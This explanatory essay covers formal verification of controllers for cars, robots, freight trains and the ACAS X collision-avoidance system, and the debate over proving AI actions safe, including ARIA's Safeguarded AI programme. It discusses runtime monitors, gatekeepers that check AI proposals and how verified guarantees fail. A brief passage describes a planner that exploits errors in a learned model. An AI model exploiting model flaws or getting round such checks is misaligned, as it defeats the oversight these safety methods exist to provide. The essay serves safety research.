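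The proof uses only simple physics. The equations $x'=v$ and $v'=a$ just define speed and acceleration. Tyres, brake pads, the slope of the road and the weather all enter through the single number $b$. Engineers have to measure $b$, and the safety guarantee depends on their getting it right. Suppose they certify the car for $b=6$ and it accelerates when it is 36 metres from an obstacle, but ice on the road limits its braking to 1.5. The car then hits the obstacle at about 17.5 metres per second, or 63 kilometres per hour, even though the proof contains no mistake.

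Using $b=1.5$ all year would prevent this, but the car would then have to keep almost four times the distance on a dry road. A better certificate would include a road-condition sensor and a separate bound for each of its readings. The car's speed also comes from a sensor. If the speed reading may be wrong by half a metre per second, the controller has to use 20.5 in the formula, which adds about 1.8 metres to the distance for $b=6$.

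**Symbolic proofs and computed enclosures.** Geretti and colleagues' competition includes a chemical reaction with three concentrations whose sum never changes. KeYmaera X proved this exactly in half a second, for all time and all reaction rates, because the three rates of change add up to zero. The programs that compute enclosures took between 1 and 105 minutes for each set of rates, covered only 40 units of time, and bounded the sum to within about 0.00001. Not every system has such a convenient invariant. For a model of enzyme activity with seven variables, KeYmaera X needed 23 million proof steps to cover the first 0.1 units of time, out of the 20 units required.

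*Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022) gives a reason to prefer a prover with a small kernel when it is fast enough. Earlier versions of many of the techniques used in the paper for differential equations turned out to be unsound.

### Sets of probability distributions

Engineers may have only partial information about how likely different values of $b$ are. Suppose tests on a road give an average $b$ of 6, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If $b$ follows a bell curve, it falls below 4 about three times in 100,000. But other distributions have the same average and standard deviation, and for some of them $b$ is 4 or less almost 6 percent of the time. A certificate that assumes a bell curve could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly 2,000.

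The theory of imprecise probability handles this by working with all the distributions that fit the evidence. Vanessa Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) motivates it with an experiment about two urns. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this preference, because the two colours in the second urn are equally likely by symmetry, so the bets are equally good. The preference makes sense for someone who judges each bet by its worst case over all possible mixtures.

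A closed, convex set $\kappa$ of distributions is called a credal set (convex means that it contains every mixture of its members). In the usual cautious decision rule, the best action $a$ maximizes the worst-case expected reward $r$:

$$\max_a\;\min_{P\in\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[r(a)\big].$$

The general safety certificate applies the same worst-case rule to the probability of failure.

**Infra-Bayesianism.** Kosoy's infra-Bayesian proposal extends this approach to agents that learn. An ordinary Bayesian agent compares hypotheses that each assign a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis could specify that braking deceleration is always at least 4 metres per second squared without predicting the weather.

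*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that infra-Bayesian theory goes beyond credal sets by attaching a number, called an offset, to each probabilistic part. The offset records how well the agent's plan would have done in situations its observations have since ruled out. Without it, the worst case can shift as observations come in, and the agent may abandon a plan that was best when the agent made it.

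Theorems about such agents usually bound their regret, which is the reward they lose compared with an agent that knew the true hypothesis from the start. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) measures regret against the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees in the worst case. If that guarantee is 0.6 per round, an agent with low regret eventually averages about 0.6 or more. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies such bounds for a wider class of problems.

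Low regret is not enough for a safety certificate, because it allows mistakes while the agent learns. In the mathematics, an agent that crashes loses only one round's reward, but a real crash may leave the car unable to continue. A certificate can avoid this problem by using credal sets without the learning theory.

### Models learned from data

If engineers have no formula for $f$, they can train a model on data and estimate $\varepsilon$ by testing it. Suppose its error never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in $n$ tests. If the true probability of a larger error were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. For $p=1/10{,}000$, this drops below 5 percent at about $n=30{,}000$. So after 30,000 tests with no larger error, the engineers can be 95 percent confident that the error exceeds $\varepsilon$ less than once in 10,000 times. If each test covers only one second, the guarantee for a whole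 hour is still weak, because the chance of staying within $\varepsilon$ throughout could be as low as $0.9999^{3600}$, or about 0.70, assuming the steps are independent.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that future situations come from the same distribution as the tests. An AI system that plans with the model can easily violate the second assumption. If the model overestimates how well the brakes work on wet bends, then plans that brake late on wet bends look unusually fast, and a planner that searches for fast plans will tend to pick them. The model's errors then affect the system far more often than they appeared in the tests.

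Another approach needs no assumption about how situations arise, but it requires a limit $L$ on how fast the model's error can change from one state to the next. If engineers test enough states that every possible state is within a distance $d$ of a tested one, the error anywhere is at most the largest measured error plus $Ld$. The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. $L$ has to come from knowledge of the system, because the error could have a narrow spike between any two tested states that the data would miss.

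*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) avoids the exponential growth for monotone systems, in which increasing any variable now never decreases any variable later. In many traffic models, for example, more cars on one road never lead to fewer cars elsewhere, so one simulation that starts with 50 cars on each road gives an upper limit for every simulation that starts with 50 or fewer on each. Alavi and colleagues used monotonicity to train barrier certificates for a traffic network with 1,000 variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659. Their guarantee applies to the simulator they queried, so a certificate for a real road network would need a further margin for the simulator's errors. The method also requires that an unacceptable state remain unacceptable when any variable increases, which suits traffic jams better than a tank that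 must be neither too full nor too empty.

### How far the methods scale

The number of variables that enclosures can handle depends mostly on whether the equations are linear. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) describes the linear part of the 2026 competition, where the largest problem that any program solved had 125,000 variables. The program CORA took 20 minutes to solve it, and neither of the two programs solved the version with a million variables. CORA also solved a random problem with 5,000 variables in 27 seconds. That result is more informative for ordinary users, because the developers could not tune their program to a problem they had not seen.

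Disturbances that vary over time can make the computation much slower. For a vibrating beam with 2,000 variables, JuliaReach took 4 seconds when the load was unknown but constant, and over 14 minutes when it could change at any moment. CORA's time less than doubled, from 37 to 68 seconds.

Nonlinear systems are much harder. Most of the problems in Geretti and colleagues' report have between two and ten variables, and the width of the starting set matters a great deal. For the enzyme model with seven variables, the four programs that computed enclosures up to time 20 gave these bounds for one of the concentrations:

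| Program | Final width, starting from 0.02 | Final width, starting from 0.1 | Final width, starting from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.031 |
| CORA | 0.004 | 0.042 | 0.060 |
| Ariadne | 0.004 | 0.029 | 0.21 |
| DynIbex | 0.01 | 0.40 | 2.07 |

A starting set ten times as wide made the final bounds 10 to 200 times as wide. All four programs enclosed the same solutions, so most of the extra width in the bottom rows comes from the method. JuliaReach had the narrowest bounds and the shortest times, but Qian and Platzer's checker later rejected its certificates for this model. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces narrows the bounds but takes more computation. DynIbex needed 363 separate runs for a pair of coupled oscillators.

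Even a narrow enclosure can be far from the physical answer if the equations are only an approximation. In the largest problem that Althoff and colleagues solved, the 125,000 variables are temperatures at the points of a grid inside a block that is hot in one corner. The task is to find the highest temperature that the centre reaches, to within about 0.0001. The answer is 0.0297 on a grid with 1,000 points, 0.0116 with 125,000 points and 0.0100 with a million. An enclosure for the coarsest grid is therefore about three times too high for the block, even though it is accurate to four decimals for the grid's equations. A certificate needs a separate bound on the error from the grid. In this problem the coarse grid overestimates the temperature, which is safe if the danger is overheating but unsafe if the centre has to reach a minimum temperature.

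## Verified controllers in aircraft, trains and robots

Engineers have proved theorems like the one about the braking car for robots, freight trains and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The proofs use simple mechanics and measured limits on speed, braking and reaction time, without any law derived from atoms. Most of the problems that turned up were in parts of the real system that the model had left out or described wrongly.

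### A robot among moving obstacles

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved safety rules for a robot that steers around obstacles on a flat floor. If the obstacles stand still, the robot may accelerate only when the nearest one is further away than the braking car's distance $D$. If they can move at up to speed $V$, the robot needs more room, because an obstacle can keep approaching until the robot has stopped. With the same worst case and the same symbols as for the car, the distance becomes

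$$D + V\left(T+\frac{v+AT}{b}\right).$$

A robot that moves at 1 metre per second, accelerates and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and decides 20 times per second needs 0.60 metres of clearance from a stationary obstacle and 1.70 metres from one that can move at 1 metre per second. The paper's list of example distances gives 0.61 metres for both. This looks like a copying error, since the speed limits listed beside the distances fit the formula. The theorem prover had checked the formula but not the list, and an engineer who relied on the list would give the robot over a metre less clearance than it needs from the moving obstacle.

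No controller can stop a person from walking into a parked robot, so the basic guarantee that Mitsch and colleagues use for moving obstacles, passive safety, is that the robot is standing still whenever a collision happens. This still allows the robot to stop in front of a forklift that is too close to brake in time. A stronger guarantee also requires the robot to leave the forklift room to stop, but the model must then include the driver's reaction time and the forklift's braking power.

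Allowing for moving obstacles lowers the robot's safe speed. With 1.25 metres to the nearest obstacle, the robot can safely travel at up to 1.48 metres per second if obstacles stand still, but only 0.77 if they can move at 1 metre per second. In a doorway with 0.25 metres to spare, these limits fall to 0.61 and 0.12. A robot with a slower control cycle cannot safely go through the doorway at all if obstacles can move at 2 metres per second. Mitsch and colleagues also proved that a robot can get across an intersection, but they had to assume that the cross traffic never stops, since a single parked vehicle could block the way forever.

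### A freight train on a slope

A long freight train needs a more detailed model, because its air brakes take time to work. The change in air pressure has to travel along the whole train, and meanwhile the slope under the train may change. In the model that the US Federal Railroad Administration uses, a train at position $p$ with speed $v$ obeys

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=a_{\text{loco}}+a_{\text{air}}+a_{\text{slope}}(p)+a_{\text{curve}}(p)+a_{\text{drag}}(v).$$

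The terms are the effects of the locomotives, air brakes, slope, track curvature and resistance to motion. Resistance depends on the speed and its square, with coefficients that come from experiments.

*Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model* (Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) proves that its controller never lets a train run past the end of the track it has permission to use. Earlier proofs about trains left out at least two of the effects in the model. The exact stopping distance involves functions that automatic provers cannot handle reliably, so the controller uses a simpler formula, which the paper proves never underestimates the distance.

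The formula also leaves less track unused than the usual method. In one simulation, a train of 11,093 tons entered a dip at 60 miles per hour. An existing braking algorithm, which adds a generous safety allowance to its estimate, stopped it 2,021 feet short of the limit. The industry's target is at most 1,000 feet. Without the allowance, the train overshot the limit by 9 feet. The verified controller stopped it 332 feet short. The simulation tests the controller against the model, not on a real track.

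The theorem assumes that the locomotives are strong enough to hold the train on the steepest slope. Kabra and colleagues simulated a heavier train whose locomotives were too weak to hold it on a 3 percent slope. It started from rest and rolled downhill past a nearby limit before its air brakes had built up enough force to stop it. No controller could have prevented this after the train was released, so someone has to check the assumption before departure.

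### The ACAS X collision-avoidance system

Large passenger aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace it. ACAS X looks up its advice in a large table. A computer produced the table by minimizing the estimated probability of a collision while limiting unnecessary disturbances to pilots. A near collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

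Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked a development version of this table, called run 13. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed.
- The pilot's own aircraft does not turn or change its horizontal speed.
- The pilot starts to follow most advisories within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. For a strengthened advisory, the pilot reacts within 3 seconds and accelerates at a third of gravity or more.
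- The system has exact information about both aircraft's positions and speeds.

Suppose that the advice is to climb at a rate of at least $w$, the current climb rate is $v<w$, and the pilot reacts at once with an acceleration of at least $a$. The lowest path that complies with this advice has the height

$$h(t)=\begin{cases} vt+\tfrac12at^2 & \text{until the climb rate reaches } w,\\[2pt] wt-\dfrac{(w-v)^2}{2a} & \text{after that.}\end{cases}$$

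Every other path that complies is at least as high, so the advice is safe if the intruder is more than 100 feet below this lowest path whenever the two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. Jeannin and colleagues found similar conditions for the other advisories and for delayed reactions. They proved in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, that a system whose advice always meets these conditions never allows a near collision in the model.

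The real table was not built to follow the conditions, so the next step was to compare the two at all 648,591,384,375 combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advice in the table. With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, the table's advice failed the condition in 15.2 billion cases (2.3 percent of the total) where different advice would have met it. The other 97.7 percent include situations in which no available advice meets the condition, so not all of them are safe.

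In one case, the pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and the intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. The aircraft will meet horizontally in about 22 seconds. If both keep these rates, the pilot's aircraft will pass about 1,000 feet above the intruder. But the table's advice is "do not climb", so the pilot levels off after climbing another 155 feet, and the two aircraft pass within 67 feet vertically. Jeannin and colleagues traced the mistake mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began improving them.

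Many of the 15.2 billion cases are less dangerous than this one appears, because the model assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, while ACAS X can change its advice every second. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore looked for advice that a second advisory could not correct. They found between 31.6 million and 898.7 million cases, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. In one of them, both aircraft are already descending and the table's advice is to keep descending. The strongest later advice to descend adds only 500 feet per minute, which is too little to avoid the other aircraft. An initial instruction to climb would have worked.

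This comparison ran on 480 processor cores for about eight days, but it covers only the points stored in the table. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between those points, so Jeannin and colleagues describe the comparison as a thorough test, not a verification. The developers also found one of the faults independently, by ordinary simulation. But the proof gave a precise standard for judging every entry in the table, including situations nobody had thought to simulate.

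Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats an encounter as a game in which the intruder can manoeuvre too. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the original theorem to show how engineers can rewrite a model without redoing its whole safety proof.

### Controllers that are neural networks

The table for a version of ACAS X meant for drones takes up more than two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers. Researchers compressed it into 45 small neural networks that need about three megabytes in total. Each network has 300 units that output the larger of their input and zero. A proof about one network might have to consider $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive units, or about $10^{90}$. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that splits the problem into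 cases only when necessary. They used it to prove, for example, that many of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching within a certain range of distances and speeds.

That statement covers a single output, but a safe flight depends on a long series of outputs. When other researchers trained networks on a simplified collision-avoidance policy and compared the networks' advice with regions proved safe, they found thousands of unsafe cases.

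In 2024, Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer connected the two kinds of proof. They first prove, in the logic used for the braking car, that any controller that satisfies a certain condition is safe for all time. A separate program then checks whether the network satisfies that condition for every input. If it does, the first proof applies to the network too, and nobody needs to understand how the network works. On a standard collision-avoidance problem, they proved that the networks were safe in some scenarios and mapped where the networks failed in others. These networks are much smaller than a language model, which has billions of parameters.

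### Checking decisions and the world at run time

If a network is too large to analyse, a separate program can check each of its decisions before the machine acts on it. ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, derives such a program from the verified model, along with a proof that the checks are correct. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* explains that ModelPlex also checks whether the physical world still fits the model. An older design, Simplex, also switches to a trusted controller when the main one behaves incorrectly.

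A small robot in a corridor shows how this works. It can drive at up to $V=25$ centimetres per second and gets a new distance reading at least every $T=0.22$ seconds, so it can cover at most 5.5 centimetres between readings. ModelPlex produces two checks:

1. Before each action, the proposed speed must be zero, or it must be between 0 and $V$ with at least 5.5 centimetres of free space ahead. If the proposal fails, the robot stops instead.
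2. After each new reading, the change in distance must be one that the model allows. If the free space has shrunk by 9 centimetres in one cycle, for instance, then something has moved towards the robot, and the model contains only stationary obstacles.

A failure of the first check does no harm, because the robot has not acted yet and the safety proof still covers it. If the second check fails, the world has already departed from the model, so the proof no longer applies. Stopping is then sensible but not proven safe, and sometimes it comes too late. On the icy road in the previous section, for example, a monitor can notice that the car is slowing too little, but the car is already braking as hard as it can and will still hit the obstacle.

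Sensor noise makes the second check harder to design, because a check that required exact agreement with the equations would constantly raise false alarms. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors measure only part of the state.

### From a proof to machine code

The proofs so far are about real numbers and idealized programs, but an actual robot runs machine code on a processor that rounds its results. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) links the safety proof to the machine code through an automatic chain of proofs. It starts with a safety proof in KeYmaera X, from which ModelPlex derives the run-time checks and the fallback. VeriPhy then replaces the real-number calculations with interval arithmetic. If the intervals are too wide to show that driving is safe, the robot stops. Finally, a compiler with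 its own correctness proof translates the program into machine code.

Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on the corridor robot, a cheap commercial model. They gave it a deliberately faulty controller that jumped to full speed near an obstacle. The fallback took over at about 4.6 centimetres, and the robot stopped with about 2.6 centimetres to spare. The theorem also requires the sensor readings to be correct within stated limits. The robot's laser sensor detected obstacles only about 94 percent of the time, so this assumption could easily fail.

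The chain of proofs depends on things that nobody has proved. Bohrer and colleagues' list of them includes about 12,000 lines of code at the core of two proof assistants and a program that solves arithmetic problems without producing a proof. VeriPhy also depends on the untrusted controller being unable to write to the memory where the safety checks are stored.

### Bugs at the edge of a proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined how often such assumptions fail in practice. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs. The study found 16 bugs:

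| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| The verified protocols themselves | 0 |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| The specification | 2 |
| The verification tools | 3 |

The result in the first row is impressive because unverified systems of this kind often have bugs in their protocols. The connecting code was typically only a few hundred lines long, but it contained most of the bugs. One system's proof assumed a reliable network, but its code sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Two of the bugs in the tools were especially serious because they could make the tools accept incorrect programs.

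The study covered only three prototypes, so its numbers do not give a general error rate. But the boundaries of the verified code seem to be the first place to look, since tests that Fonseca and colleagues wrote for them could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

The study left out hardware faults, which can break a guarantee even when all the software is correct. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported that when a program rapidly and repeatedly accesses one row of memory, the electrical disturbance can change bits in neighbouring rows. They found this effect, now called Rowhammer, in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A year later, researchers at Google showed that an ordinary program could use it to take control of a computer.

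Proofs that an operating system isolates programs from one another usually assume ideal memory, in which a bit keeps its value until a program with permission changes it. This assumption is not a sound abstraction of the chip, in the first section's sense, because the physics allows changes that it excludes. VeriPhy's assumption about memory could fail in the same way. Manufacturers have added error correction and extra refreshing of the charges that store the bits, but researchers have since found ways around several of these defences.

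Ordinary programs rarely access memory in the pattern that causes Rowhammer, but a program designed to exploit it can do so constantly. A failure rate measured in normal use would therefore understate the risk, as it would for a planner that exploits errors in a learned model.

### Opponents and open environments

Some of the proofs in this section allow for an opponent, but only one that acts by moving. Mitsch and colleagues let obstacles move in any way below the speed limit $V$, so their theorem holds even if a skilled driver is trying to hit the robot while it moves. The ACAS X games let the intruder choose its manoeuvres. The models do not include opponents who send false position reports, tamper with the controller or persuade a pilot to ignore its advice.

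Even without an opponent, people can do things that a model leaves out. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting advice. Jeannin and colleagues mention this accident, but it could not happen in their model, which has no air traffic controller and assumes the pilot always follows the advisory. Adding a controller would still leave other omissions. The proofs succeed because each one covers a few moving objects with known limits, whereas a robot in a busy hospital would meet objects and people whose behaviour nobody had listed in advance.

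Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, funded by the agency ARIA, set out to apply proofs to larger systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* lists possible uses in electricity grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project in which many learning agents would help match electricity supply and demand. Grid operators have been unwilling to adopt such agents without safety guarantees. The project's first objective is to develop test problems of varying difficulty, and any proof about a working grid would come much later.

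After the programme turned to cybersecurity, Ammann's team issued a funding call for the most ambitious security-critical systems that people can verify with today's AI. The team also offered separate funding to teams that would try to break those systems. Applications closed on 1 July 2026, so the teams have had only a few months to produce results.

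## The dispute over proving AI actions safe

The proofs about trains, aircraft and robots only had to cover slopes, brakes and moving obstacles. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI want proofs that also hold against an AI system that is smarter than its overseers. Critics think such proofs would leave out most of what makes advanced AI dangerous. The two sides have argued about this publicly since 2024, and in one case have bet money on it.

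### The case for proof

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that no AI can do what is provably impossible relies on physics, because even a superintelligence has to obey physical laws. Proponents give the example of AI hardware that works only in an approved place. Suppose a chip holds a secret key and has to answer a coded question from a server within a millisecond. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. The argument relies only on the speed limit of special relativity, which is as well tested as anything in physics. But a timely answer shows only that a machine with the key is nearby. If someone copies the key to a second machine near the server, the chip could be anywhere, even though the proof would still be valid.

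Dalrymple and colleagues rely less on fundamental law. They want cautious models of limited domains, and they want developers of dangerous systems to be responsible for showing that the systems are safe. They compare this to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. The example supports their case for models but does not support derivations from fundamental physics, because bridge engineers used approximate theories of beams and loads, measured the strength of their steel, and added generous margins.

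The halting problem seems to threaten any plan to prove AI actions safe, since some safe systems have no safety proof. Omohundro answers this well in the discussion below Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, pointing out that engineers can design systems whose safety they can prove, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems. Omohundro also claims that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, every safety property a system has comes with a formal proof. This goes too far, because the theorem guarantees a proof only if the property holds in every situation the axioms allow. If the axioms leave open that a tank overflows, its safety can't be proved until someone adds another assumption about the tank, even if the tank is in fact safe.

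### Symbols and machines

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gave the most detailed criticism. Its first objection is that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50 percent to 40 percent.

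Omohundro replied that people confidently cross the world's five million bridges because engineers follow precise design rules. Lean could check that a design follows the rules, and anyone could then check the certificate without trusting the designer. A commenter objected that the rules are meant for designers who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and look for a weakness the rules don't cover. Omohundro agreed that present practice would not withstand a powerful adversary, and argued that this makes proofs against whole classes of attack more necessary. That may be so, but someone would still have to specify which attacks each class includes.

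The two sides also disagree about how much certainty the plan promises. A commenter pointed out that the 2024 framework allows a bound on the probability of harm and does not require zero failures. Dickson answered that for the worst threats only a bound very close to zero is worth having. A DNA synthesizer with a 1 percent chance of producing a pathogen on each order has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one in 100 independent orders. At the tank's tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the chance over 100 orders would be 1 percent, which is still high for a pandemic.

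Another of Dickson's objections is harder to answer. Even if a proof is valid, a customer may not be able to tell whether it describes the actual machine, which could have hidden parts or manufacturing defects. Omohundro's solution is hardware that senses tampering and erases its secret keys. This protects a machine after it leaves the factory, but someone still has to trust the factory. In the revised plan for the Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann lists as an open problem how to give people who didn't produce a proof good reason to believe that it is about the system in question.

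In a recent example from cryptography, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reported five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code itself. Symbolic Software is a party to the dispute, but both claims could be true if the vulnerabilities are in the libraries' unverified code, which customers also run.

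### Starting data, biology and people

Dickson also argues that nobody can measure the starting state of the world well enough. Google researchers mapped one millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes and would show only the wiring.

This objection assumes that a proof has to simulate the future from exact data. Omohundro's counterexample is a weight on a spring. Its energy

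$$E=\tfrac12mv^2+\tfrac12kx^2$$

never changes, so the weight never moves further than $\sqrt{2E/k}$ from the centre. Anyone who knows an upper limit on $E$ can bound the motion for all time without knowing where the weight is now. Barrier certificates and enclosures extend the same idea to friction, disturbances and ranges of starting states. For machines, then, the objection is weak. But as another commenter noted, nobody has found such a convenient quantity for a brain or a large neural network.

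Biology is even harder to model. Dickson mentions a 2022 simulation of 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which had two billion atoms. Simulating the roughly 36 trillion cells in a human body for a year would take almost $10^{18}$ times as much computation, even if human cells were equally simple. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI safety researcher, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proofs of biological safety would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

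Proponents reply that they want to prove that a DNA synthesizer prints only sequences that a regulator has signed, and that they never proposed to simulate a body. This replaces a question about biology with much easier questions about cryptography and tamper-proof hardware. But the regulator must still judge the biology, and may approve a harmful sequence by mistake. Omohundro notes that the security of digital signatures rests on unproved mathematical assumptions, such as that certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

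The proponents have no comparable reply for harm that works through people's minds. Dickson's example is a genuine photograph that misleads because someone posts it out of context. Nobody can define misinformation precisely enough to rule out such a post, or say in advance whose mind the model would have to include. Omohundro answers that complicated cases like DNA safety or city driving "aren't the low hanging fruit we are proposing", and that the aim for now is software, hardware and institutions that a hostile AI cannot exploit.

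These modest aims are a retreat from controlling superintelligence, as one commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024) pointed out. Proving that a voting system counts correctly is useful, but it does not stop an AI from designing a bioweapon. Omohundro called these aims a first stage, without which later stages are impossible.

### Whether anyone would accept the restrictions

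Simple methods can't prove useful properties of a large neural network directly, because interval bounds become too wide after a few layers. Omohundro therefore wants to let the network act only if it produces a small program or control rule with a proof attached, rather than trying to verify the network itself. A commenter called this "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it applied to every potentially dangerous use, because companies whose AI systems could act without proofs would get far more done.

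Tegmark's answer, given in an early talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, is that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without such bounds. A law would remove the competitive disadvantage within one country, but removing it between countries would take an international agreement.

Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that safety depends on the people and institutions around a machine as well as on the machine, so a proof about the machine can't guarantee it. Partly for this reason, Hatfield-Dodds declined an offer to co-author the 2024 framework, but supports the research as one approach among several. Some proponents have moved toward this view and now describe proofs as one imperfect layer of protection among many.

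### The bet on a lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's article lists fourteen projects that would advance the plan. One is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds thought this would test the whole approach and offered to bet against the lock at ten-to-one odds. Omohundro declined, explaining that he was saying the projects should happen, not predicting that they would. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

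The terms require a formally verified design and at least three working copies of the lock by the end of 2026. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and lockpickers get to study it beforehand. If these conditions are met, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick the lock, and Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail.

Goldhaber later wrote that the chance had fallen below 10 percent because no relevant project had started in the previous six months, but did not concede. At those stakes, Goldhaber would break even with a 9 percent chance of winning. The first deadline is less than four weeks away and nobody seems to have announced such a lock, so Hatfield-Dodds will very probably win.

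We would learn little about physics from a loss, because mechanics describes a lock's few small metal parts very well. The hard part is defining picking. One commenter asked whether a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts would count. Omohundro suggested separating the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that probing with a pick gives no feedback. That might well work, but apparently nobody has built it.

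### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed

ARIA has backed Ammann's Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme began in 2024 with a much bigger aim than it has now, which it described as developing "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". The plan was to show that AI could run things like supply chains under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks the AI's proposals.

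The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools, specialised machine learning, and applications. In April 2025, University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams were starting on applications. Then the plan changed several times:

- **November 2025.** Dalrymple, who directed the programme, cancelled the second phase of the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million for this part went to the tools instead.
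- **2026.** Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. The programme dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications, though the existing projects could finish.
- **May 2026.** Ammann's new plan made protection against cyberattacks the first priority, since international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.
- **Later in 2026.** Ammann's team awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

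The programme is due to end in late 2027. Robots, industrial processes and water systems are still on its list of possible applications.

None of the reasons for these changes was a gap in physics. The programme had hoped that the most dangerous AI models would not become openly available, but it concluded that this hope was wrong. A gatekeeper cannot protect against a model that anyone can download and run without one. Software also gives faster results, and Ammann cites as a precedent an American military research project in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a helicopter with people on board.

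The programme's theoretical work doesn't depend on fundamental physics either. Its goal is a common language that can combine differential equations, random processes, hybrid systems and other kinds of model. Whoever builds the model decides where the equations come from.

### Three actions

Omohundro thinks the foundations are in place. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, he wrote that physicists already have "a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws", and cited the physicist Sean Carroll. Carroll argues that the Standard Model and general relativity together account for everything in daily life, at energies below about $10^{11}$ electronvolts per particle (a chemical bond involves less than 10).

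One commenter doubted this, arguing that nobody could work out how water freezes under pressure from quantum field theory alone, and that physicists use experiments to get from one level of description to the next. Another replied that a sufficiently powerful computer running the Standard Model, with no adjustments, would get the freezing point of water right. They are talking about different kinds of rigor. Carroll's claim is about agreement with reality, and the evidence for it is very good. The first commenter is right about derivation and computation. Omohundro's word "formal" is wrong for now, because nobody has constructed the full Standard Model as a mathematical object without putting spacetime on a grid.

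Whether this blocks a safety proof depends on the action:

| | Moving a robot arm | Running a chemical plant | Releasing a synthesized molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Theory needed** | Mechanics of rigid bodies, with friction | Reaction rates, heat and fluid flow | Quantum chemistry, atmospheric chemistry, biology |
| **Definition** | Good, except for some contacts with friction | Good for a well-mixed tank, harder for a turbulent one | Good for the molecule, missing for "harm to a living thing" |
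| **Derivation** | No useful error bound from atoms | No useful error bound for reaction rates | None for effects on a body or an ecosystem |
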